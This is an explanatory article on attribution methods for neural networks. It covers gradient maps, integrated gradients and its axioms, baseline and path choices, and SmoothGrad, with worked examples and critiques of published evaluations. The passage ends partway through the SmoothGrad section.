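# Attribution methods for neural networks: integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and input perturbation

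## What an attribution is, and where the plain gradient fails

An attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one output, and assigns each part of the input a number representing how much it contributed to the output. Researchers developed these methods mainly for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on so many learned weights that reading the weights explains very little. Developers use attributions to look for faults in a model. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggest that attributions could also show a doctor which part of a scan led a network to predict a disease.

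The standard example is an image classifier. Suppose a network labels a photograph "boat", and we want to know which pixels led to that label. The network computes one number for every possible label and picks the label with the largest. The number for "boat" is the score, the output we want to explain. An attribution is a list of numbers for one input and one score, with one number for each feature of the input. Features are pixels here, words or pieces of words in a text model, and columns in a table. When the list is drawn as a picture over the photograph, it is called an attribution map, saliency map or heatmap. Red often marks pixels that raised the score, and blue marks pixels that lowered it.

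Most methods measure a feature's effect in one of two ways. One is to deliberately change the input, which is called a perturbation, and observe how the score changes. The other is to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when each feature changes by a tiny amount. Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. For photographs, people commonly choose a black image, though nothing about the network requires it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists alternatives that include the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image.

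### Gradient maps

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient itself as the explanation. For a two-class classifier, they computed the gradient of the positive class's probability at the input. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the response. They tried this on a model that uses counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations. They ranked the substructures by average gradient across 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already held responsible for mutations ranked near the top, and the five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138 out of 142. The gradient suits this problem well because a chemist who wants to make a compound safer needs to know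 which change would help.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to a deep image classifier with a thousand labels. The argument starts from a linear score, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and that function's weights are the gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes all these weights in one backward pass. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues kept the gradient's largest absolute value across the three colour channels.

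The maps were good enough to find objects. In a 2013 competition, the method failed to locate the object in 46.4% of the test images, with five guesses allowed, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This was a respectable result for a network that had learned from labels alone, without any object positions. But because the maps use absolute values, they cannot separate the pixels that count as evidence for "boat" from those that count against it.

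### Two questions that the gradient runs together

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an investor with one more dollar to place should put it in the second investment, whatever they already hold. But if the investor holds $100,000 of the first and $1,000 of the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second for $10,000, which reverses the ranking given by the gradient.

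Both rankings are correct because they answer different questions. One question is how the score would respond to a tiny change in a feature, and the other is how much the feature contributes to the score compared with its absence. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Montavon, Samek and Müller use a car detector to make the same distinction between what makes an image more or less of a car and what makes it a car. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of answer local attribution and the second global attribution, though elsewhere in the field "global" means a description of the model's behaviour over all inputs.

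The dollar figures come from multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature, a method called gradient times input, xᵢ·∂S/∂xᵢ. In a linear model it is exact. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the predicted capital by $105,000, and setting both features to zero lowers it by the sum of the two figures, which is the whole prediction. If the model has a constant term, the figures add up to the score minus the score at the zero baseline, a property called completeness.

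Some of this holds in deeper models. Many networks consist of layers of weighted sums followed by ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sums contain no added constants, doubling the input doubles the score, and the products of gradient and input still sum to the score, as Montavon and colleagues show. Most networks in use do have constants, so this result does not cover them. Even without constants, a single product may not equal the effect of removing its feature, because removing one feature can switch ReLUs on or off and so change what the others contribute.

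*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. The method therefore implicitly uses a baseline of zero, and a feature whose value is zero always receives an attribution of zero, however much the network depends on it. The maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, but Ancona and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph itself, since each gradient is multiplied by a pixel value.

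### The flat part of the curve

The clearest failure needs only one feature and one ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. At the baseline, 1 − x is 1, the ReLU passes it on, and f is 0. As x grows the function climbs with slope 1 until x = 1, where f reaches 1. Beyond that point 1 − x is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and f stays at 1 for good.

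| x | 1 − x | ReLU(1 − x) | f(x) | gradient | gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score has risen from 0 to 1, and only x could have raised it. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input. The zero is correct for tiny changes, since moving x from 2 to 2.01 makes no difference to the score. But it is wrong to read it as "x did not matter", which is how most people would read a dark pixel on an attribution map.

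Baehrens and colleagues had already described this problem with an example in which a cluster of points from one class lies between two clusters from the other. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero. They suggested using second derivatives, which show which direction matters but not its sign. They had no such remedy for regions where the probability is flat.

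Flat regions are common. Sigmoid and tanh units, which squash their input into a fixed range, level off at both ends, and a probability close to one can barely rise. A classifier's gradient may therefore be least informative when the classifier is most confident, at least if the score is a probability.

Removing the feature works better here. Setting x back to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, so x receives the full credit. But this works only because there is one feature. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small two-input network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When a and b are both 1, the score is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the score at 1, because the other is enough on its own. Removing one input at a time therefore gives both inputs zero attribution, as does the gradient.

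The gradient can also overstate an input's contribution. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input is 0 when x is just below 10. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the gradient has jumped to 1, so gradient times input is 10.01. The remaining −10 comes from the constant term, which attribution maps don't show.

Users also complained that gradient maps are noisy. Neighbouring pixels get very different values, so the map looks like speckle. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, is meant to reduce this noise.

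### Which methods alter the input

The later methods differ in what they do to the input, which affects how they can fail. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at a series of inputs between the baseline and the real one. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. Occlusion covers part of the image and measures the drop in the score, and its relatives (learned masks, LIME, SHAP) remove or replace parts in other patterns. All of these methods run the network on altered inputs. Some of those inputs may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, which would make the network's response to them arbitrary.

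Layer-wise relevance propagation runs the network once, on the real input, and needs no altered inputs. It then passes the score backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, until every pixel holds a portion. Surveys often still group it with the other methods. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, put it with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad because all three send a signal backwards through the network, and separate these from methods that remove features. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, instead separate methods that propagate from methods that test the response to local perturbations, among which they count gradients. The second grouping is more useful for judging the risk from strange inputs. Propagation avoids that risk, but its numbers are harder to tie to any observable change in the output.

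### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model does, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. The two differ when the model relies on something a person would consider irrelevant. Samek and Müller describe a winning entry in an image recognition contest that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, which many of the horse photographs carried. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the watermark, but people who judge maps by eye will tend to prefer an incorrect one that outlines the horse. Ancona and colleagues warn that such judgements favour methods that match human expectations over methods that reflect what the network does.

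Measuring faithfulness is hard because no photograph comes with a list of true contributions to compare the attributions with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that even requiring the attributions to sum to the prediction gives only one equation, with as many unknowns as there are features. An obvious substitute is a removal test, in which we blank out the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the score falls. If it does, the pixels may have been important, or the altered image may be so unlike the training data that the score would have fallen anyway.

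The result of a removal test can also depend on how many pixels are removed. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps for a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle, which a person might find convincing because a zero has a hole there. The occlusion map was more scattered. When they blanked pixels one by one in the order of each ranking, the score changed faster with the occlusion ranking for about the first twenty pixels, and faster with the integrated gradients ranking after that. They interpret this to mean that occlusion is better at finding pixels that matter individually, and integrated gradients at finding pixels that matter as a group.

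Part of the problem would remain even with complete knowledge of the network. In the two-input function above, with a and b both at 1, removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1. No pair of attributions can match all three effects by addition, since the single removals require both to be 0 and the joint removal requires them to sum to 1. Giving each input one half gets the joint removal right and both single removals wrong. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, predict the effect of every possible removal only if the model behaves linearly. For other models, someone has to choose which effects the attribution should preserve.

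Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would separate the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the model or the side effects of altering the data. So they listed properties that any attribution method should have and looked for a method that has them. The first property is that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model's scores for them also differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

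## Integrated gradients: adding up gradients between a baseline and the input

If the score rises along the way from the baseline but levels off before the input, the gradient at the input misses that rise, as it did for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and F for the function that turns an input into the score. The attribution of feature i is

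IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α marks the position on the line, from the baseline at α = 0 to the real input at α = 1. If the baseline is a black image, the inputs in between are darker versions of the real image. The integral is the average gradient of the score with respect to feature i along the line. Multiplying this average by the difference between the feature's real value and its baseline value gives the feature's contribution to the score.

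In practice a sum over a finite number of points replaces the integral:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, form the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Compute the gradient of the score at each of these m inputs.
4. Average the m gradients, separately for each feature.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two are not close, increase m.

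Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. For a translation system, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000 steps. Each step requires one gradient computation, and the network does not have to be modified. With a single step and a baseline of zero, the procedure reduces to gradient times input.

### Three small functions by hand

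For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, five steps evaluate the gradient at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where it is 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives an attribution of 0.8. The exact attribution is 1, because the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, which averages to 0.5. The error shows up in the check in step 6, since the score rises by 1 but the attribution is only 0.8. With 25 steps, the attribution is 0.96.

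The method also works for 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) at a = b = 1, where the gradient and removing one input at a time both gave a and b zero attribution. Along the line from (0, 0), a and b increase together, and the function rises from 0 to 1 by the time each reaches 0.5. The two inputs contribute equally to that rise, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a third function, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The points on the line are (α, 3α). Since x₁ is always the smaller number, the gradient is (1, 0) along the whole line, and the attributions are 1 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 3 × 0 = 0 for x₂. They add up to the score of 1, as expected.

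The model depends on x₂ even though its attribution is zero, since setting x₂ back to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives x₂ nothing because x₁ alone limits the score at every point on the line. Shapley values, which average over every order in which one could switch the features from baseline to input, give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

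### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the formula using properties they call axioms, two of which they treat as fundamental. The first is sensitivity, which the plain gradient does not satisfy. It requires that a feature get some credit if it alone accounts for a change in the score. The second is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks have the same attributions if they produce the same output for every possible input, however differently they compute it. Training can settle on different weights that compute the same function, and an explanation of the function should not depend on which weights training reached. Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance because a gradient depends only on the function. Layer-wise relevance propagation does not satisfy this axiom.

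Another axiom, dummy, requires that a feature get zero attribution if the score never depends on it. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′). Symmetry applies to two features that can be swapped without ever changing the score. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must receive equal attributions.

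Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that adding up a function's slope over an interval gives its total change. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at position α on the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

with the gradient taken at that position. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions. Sensitivity then comes for free. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for all the others, so that feature must account for the entire change.

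ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient does not exist. The original proof of completeness assumed only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough, even in one dimension. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness under two stronger conditions. The score must change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and the gradient must exist at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail. For example, it fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which lies entirely along the kink.

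The formula goes back to a 1974 book on game theory by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and economists later used it to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. In that setting, F is the cost of meeting the demands, the baseline is zero demand, and the attributions are the participants' shares of the cost. The method scales up everyone's demand together from zero and charges each participant the average marginal cost along the way for each unit of their demand. Completeness is required because the shares have to add up to the total cost.

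### Other paths and the uniqueness claim

The path from the baseline to the input can be any curve, not just a straight line. For each small step along it, every feature receives credit equal to its gradient times its own change. Each curve gives a different attribution method, and together these are called path methods. They all satisfy completeness, by the same argument as before.

Lerma and Lucas use F = x₁·x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), to show how much the path matters. If we draw the path in a unit square, the attribution of x₁ is the area below it and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always add up to 1. The straight line gives one half to each variable. A path that raises x₁ all the way before it raises x₂ gives all of the attribution to x₂.

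Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with a uniqueness argument. They cited a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing in 2004, and concluded that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They also proved that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They made an exception for methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values, which they thought would take too much computation for networks with thousands of inputs.

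Both steps of the argument have counterexamples. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas therefore constructed a path that is straight in that case and bends otherwise. This path satisfies the axiom but gives different attributions from the straight line. They call their construction artificial and see no reason to use it instead of the straight line.

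Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a deeper problem in the use of Friedman's theorem. The theorem concerns costs that never fall when demand rises, and it allows only shares that are zero or positive. A network's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Once they are, methods that use paths that double back can also satisfy the axioms. With x₁·x₂, for example, a path could start at (0, 0) and go once around the edge of the square, raising x₁, raising x₂, lowering x₁ and lowering x₂, and then raise x₁ and x₂ in turn to reach (1, 1). This gives attributions of −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which correctly add up to 1 and satisfy the other three axioms. But no average of paths that only move forward could give a negative attribution here, because raising either input never lowers the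 product. The four axioms therefore allow more methods than the 2017 paper claimed.

Lundstrom and colleagues closed this gap with one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if no feature lowers the score at any point as it moves from its baseline value to its input value. Only methods that use forward-moving paths, and averages of such methods, satisfy all the axioms.

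Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, completed the repair by proving that only integrated gradients satisfies each of several lists of axioms. One list starts from methods that use a single forward-moving path and adds symmetry and affine scale invariance. Under affine scale invariance, converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change its attribution. Any input and baseline can be rescaled to ones and zeros, so the path must keep the same shape for all of them. This rules out the path that bends only when values differ.

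Another of their lists includes a rule for products of powers, which divides the score among the features in proportion to their exponents. For example, let F = (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰ × (x₂ − x′₂), with both features 2 above their baselines, so that the score is 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the score to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, whereas Shapley values attribute half to each. For smooth functions, this rule and a continuity requirement are enough to determine integrated gradients.

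A third list includes proportionality. If the score depends only on the sum of the features, and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value. This is natural when the features are dollar amounts put in by different investors, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for a network's inputs.

So integrated gradients is unique given the axioms, but someone who rejects one of the extra axioms has no reason to accept the conclusion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that any attribution method is the single best, since no method in cost sharing has every desirable property. The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use.

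### Faults found in working networks

In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues also applied the method to several trained networks, and two of the results were useful for debugging. The more convincing one concerns a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours, which one would not expect from a network that uses molecular structure. The team checked the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with the features of pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond contributed identically. They could therefore confirm the design fault without relying on the attributions.

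The other case is a network that predicts whether the answer to a question should be a number, a date, a yes or no, or some other text. Most of the highlighted words were sensible. "How many" indicated a number, and so did "total number", which someone could add as a trigger to a hand-written rule system. But the network also used the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, as in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than a rival. A classifier should not rely on a name in this way. The evidence is weaker than in the chemistry case because it consists of the attribution alone. Putting "charles" into other kinds of question would have tested this directly.

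An attribution map can still require a lot of interpretation. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions clustered on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, with positive values around the edge of each lesion and negative values inside it. They interpret this to mean that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. The pattern could also reflect the black baseline, because a lesion's dark interior and its bright surroundings differ from black by different amounts.

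### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the input's score itself and the user can ignore the baseline when interpreting them. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal, which a low score does not guarantee. For example, someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If that picture were the baseline, an explanation of an elephant photograph could contain artefacts of the altered picture.

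"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black image as the baseline for photographs. Random noise would also qualify, but a black image may show edges more cleanly. For text, the paper sets every word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, to zero. No real sentence has all-zero embeddings, but the paper argues that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance.

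With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution whatever the gradients are, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. The network may well rely on the bird's black plumage, but the map will leave it blank. Any feature that equals its baseline value has the same problem, so a white baseline would leave a white swan blank. One remedy, from a tutorial for the software library TensorFlow, is to average the results for a black and a white baseline. A black pixel then gets half the attribution that the white baseline alone would give it.

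Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues published in 2021, averages over many baselines drawn from the training images. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, the motive was that plain black and white images are out-of-distribution. The attributions add up to the image's score minus the average score of the baselines, which is a natural comparison for explaining why this image scored higher than a typical one. The method takes more computation because each baseline needs its own line of gradients. It also only partly solves the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, because the points between two photographs are superimpositions of both, and these are rare in training data too.

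*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) picks extra baselines from the line between the original baseline and the input, and averages the resulting attributions. A baseline halfway along the line includes gradients only from the second half, so the average counts gradients near the input more often than those near the original baseline. If the baselines are spread evenly, this is equivalent to weighting the gradient at position α by α, and it takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients.

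They prove that this cuts the variance caused by random noise in the gradients to one third. In 1,000 trials on three functions of three variables, with artificial noise added to the gradients, they measured variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. This confirms the algebra, but the test did not involve a trained network, and the benefit is doubtful even in their own setting. The weighting reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 58% of its former value, but for a linear function it also halves every attribution, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution.

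The method also does not satisfy completeness in its usual form, because the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the average score along the line. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the attribution of x falls from 1 to 0.25 because the method gives little weight to the early part of the line, where the score rises.

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) object to the rule that the baseline should have a score near zero. They work with DETR, a network that finds objects and draws a box around each. DETR outputs boxes and class scores even for a completely black image, so a neutral input can't be expected to produce a neutral output. They propose choosing the baseline from the input alone and accepting whatever output results. The attributions then explain the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the image being explained. This approach seems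 right, and it lets a user pick any image as the baseline, depending on which comparison is of interest.

Their proposal for judging the results is less convincing. They want to replace removal tests with the attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output. But every path method closes this gap if the steps are small enough. For x₁·x₂, the path that gave −1 and 2 has an attribution error of zero, and so does the straight line that gave one half to each feature. The attribution error measures how good the numerical approximation is, not whether the credit went to the right features. Later impossibility theorems showed that completeness even limits what attributions can establish.

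### Choosing the path

Maps from integrated gradients are often speckled, with high values scattered over the background. One explanation is that the gradient fluctuates sharply along the straight path from the baseline to the input, and the sum adds up these fluctuations. This explanation has led to several methods that keep the baseline but change the path.

Guided integrated gradients builds its path one step at a time. At each step it moves the features with the smallest gradients, which keeps the path away from regions where the score changes erratically. The path therefore depends on the model as well as the input. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that symmetry is preserved as long as two interchangeable features have equal values at every point of the path. The steps must be computed in sequence, which makes the method slower. Xu and colleagues proposed blur integrated gradients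 in 2020. Its path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. It needs no black image, so a black pixel can receive credit if blurring changes its value.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also go from coarse to fine, but they use singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the grid each accounts for. The path first adds the largest patterns, which usually capture the broad layout of the picture, and adds fine texture and noise late. A setting controls how much the patterns overlap in time, and at one extreme the path becomes the ordinary straight line. Completeness, dummy and implementation invariance still hold, since only the path has changed.

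They tested it on three image collections and three networks. In their main test, they added pixels to an image in order of attribution and tracked the network's confidence, then deleted pixels in the same order and subtracted the second result from the first, so a higher score is better. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the smallest network scored 0.34 with the spectral path, 0.31 with the blur path, 0.25 with the guided path and 0.16 with the straight line. But with the same type of network on photographs of cats and dogs, the blur path scored 0.55 and the spectral path 0.52. In a small trial on text, the spectral path approached the results of the straight line only when its settings made it nearly straight. Kim and colleagues state that their mathematical argument justifies the order of the patterns but does not prove that the attributions are faithful.

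Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line and change how each step's credit is shared. They take the change in the score over one step and divide it among the features with the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of feature i and τ is a setting, usually 3. The weights add up to 1, so completeness holds. A large τ pushes them towards equal shares, and a small τ concentrates them on the features with the largest gradients.

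The formula gives weight even to a feature that has no effect on the model's output, because the feature's gradient is zero and exp(0) is 1. For example, if a model with two inputs returns x₁, then with τ = 3 the weights are 0.58 for x₁ and 0.42 for x₂. The method therefore breaks the dummy axiom, which even the plain gradient satisfies.

Myana and colleagues tested the method on six networks with ImageNet photographs. When they removed or restored pixels in order of attribution, it led the next-best method by only 0.44% on average. Its average lead in matching the outlines of objects was about 28%, though this measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Their most striking claim is that its maps are about 55 times more stable under small changes to the image, but two of the three stability measures depend on how large the numbers in the map are. On the third, which measures the change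 relative to the map's own size, the lead ranges from 1.4 to about 13 times. Some of this stability is to be expected because the weights stay close to equal, and a map with equal shares everywhere would be very stable but useless. Myana and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee faithfulness.

The designers of all four 2026 proposals ran the tests themselves. The older guided and blur paths have been tested by two outside teams, Kim and colleagues and Myana and colleagues, who compared them with their own methods. The table gives both teams' deletion scores on ImageNet. A lower score is better because it means the model's confidence fell faster as the highlighted pixels were removed.

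| Tested by | Network | Straight line | Guided path | Blur path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet18 | 0.097 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| | VGG16 | 0.069 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| | InceptionV3 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| Myana and colleagues | ResNet101 | 0.388 | 0.577 | 0.430 |
| | EfficientNet | 0.477 | 0.560 | 0.457 |
| | MobileNetV4 | 0.467 | 0.563 | 0.457 |
| | ViT-Base | 0.649 | 0.795 | 0.654 |
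| | EVA-02 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.711 |
| | DeiT3 | 0.679 | 0.784 | 0.694 |

In the first paper's tests, the guided path and the blur path both beat the straight line on all three networks. In the second paper's tests, the guided path loses to the straight line on all six networks, and the blur path beats the straight line on only three. The papers test different networks, and the much higher scores in the second suggest that their deletion procedures also differ, so the results don't show which difference caused the reversal. Anyone choosing a path for a new network can't rely on either ranking and would have to rerun the comparison on that network.

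## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed dealing with speckled maps by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. This is simpler than changing the path and needs neither a path nor a baseline.

### Why gradient maps are speckled

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same ReLUs are active and jumps when one of them switches on or off. A deep network has so many ReLUs that even a tiny change to the input can switch some of them.

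Smilkov and colleagues showed this for a single pixel. They took a correctly classified photograph and moved gradually from it to a copy altered by a random perturbation too small to see. The network labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) show in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that depth makes this worse. They built small networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLUs per layer and random, untrained weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

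This happens because the gradient is a sum over all paths through active ReLUs. A typical input activates half the ReLUs in each layer, and a second input activates only half of those. The proportion of paths that the two inputs share therefore halves with every layer, and the correlation between their gradients falls to 1/2ᴸ after L layers, or about 0.001 for ten layers. In residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L if the networks also rescale the signals between layers. The proofs cover only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect.

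These results describe how the gradient changes from one input to another, but speckle is variation between pixels within a single map. A linear model with irregular weights has a speckled map even though its gradient is the same at every input, so averaging over noisy copies would not remove the speckle.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern in image networks. Many of these networks shrink the image by sliding a small grid of weights across it two positions at a time, so each position is multiplied by only some of the weights. If a two-by-two grid contains three weights of 1 and one of −1, one position in four gets a gradient of −1 and the others get 1. This produces a regular checkerboard. Herdt and colleagues found that this pattern dominated maps of hidden layers.

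### The procedure and the evidence for it

For a score S and an input x, SmoothGrad computes

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ)

where ∇S is the gradient, n is the number of noisy copies and εₖ is the noise in copy k. Each pixel's noise comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The steps are:

1. Choose σ as a percentage of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values.
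2. Add fresh noise to the original image.
3. Compute the gradient of the score at the noisy image, always for the same class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 n times and average the gradients pixel by pixel.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, though the best level depends on the image. For pixel values from 0 to 255, σ is then about 26 to 51, which leaves visible grain. This noise is far stronger than in the single-pixel experiment, so averaging out fluctuations too fine to see can't be the whole reason for choosing this level. The network also has to process grainy images that may be unlike its training data. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

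All of this evidence is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images themselves and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object, not the background. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, gave sharper maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. The researchers also compared maps for two classes in the same picture, such as cat and dog, and judged that SmoothGrad separated the classes better.

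"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reported no scores and no independent raters, arguing that nobody knew how to evaluate a map quantitatively. Its criteria measure whether a map looks plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. The paper conjectured that noisy maps come from noisy gradients, but allowed that random noise might instead affect some textures more than others.

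A map's appearance also depends on how the gradients are displayed. A few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, so the map may be almost entirely black unless the software caps the values, for example at the 99th percentile. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign.

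### The gradient of a blurred model

SmoothGrad has an exact interpretation that does not depend on how the maps look. Suppose we replace the score S with a blurred score, whose value at x is the average of S over all noisy copies of x:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

Here E means the average over the noise. For any network made of weighted sums and ReLUs, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

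∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred model, whose score at each input is the original model's score averaged over a neighbourhood of size σ. This holds only if the software averages the signed gradients. If it takes absolute values first, positive and negative gradients can't cancel, and the result no longer estimates the gradient of the blurred score.

A function with fine ripples shows what the blur removes. Let

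F(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(1000x)

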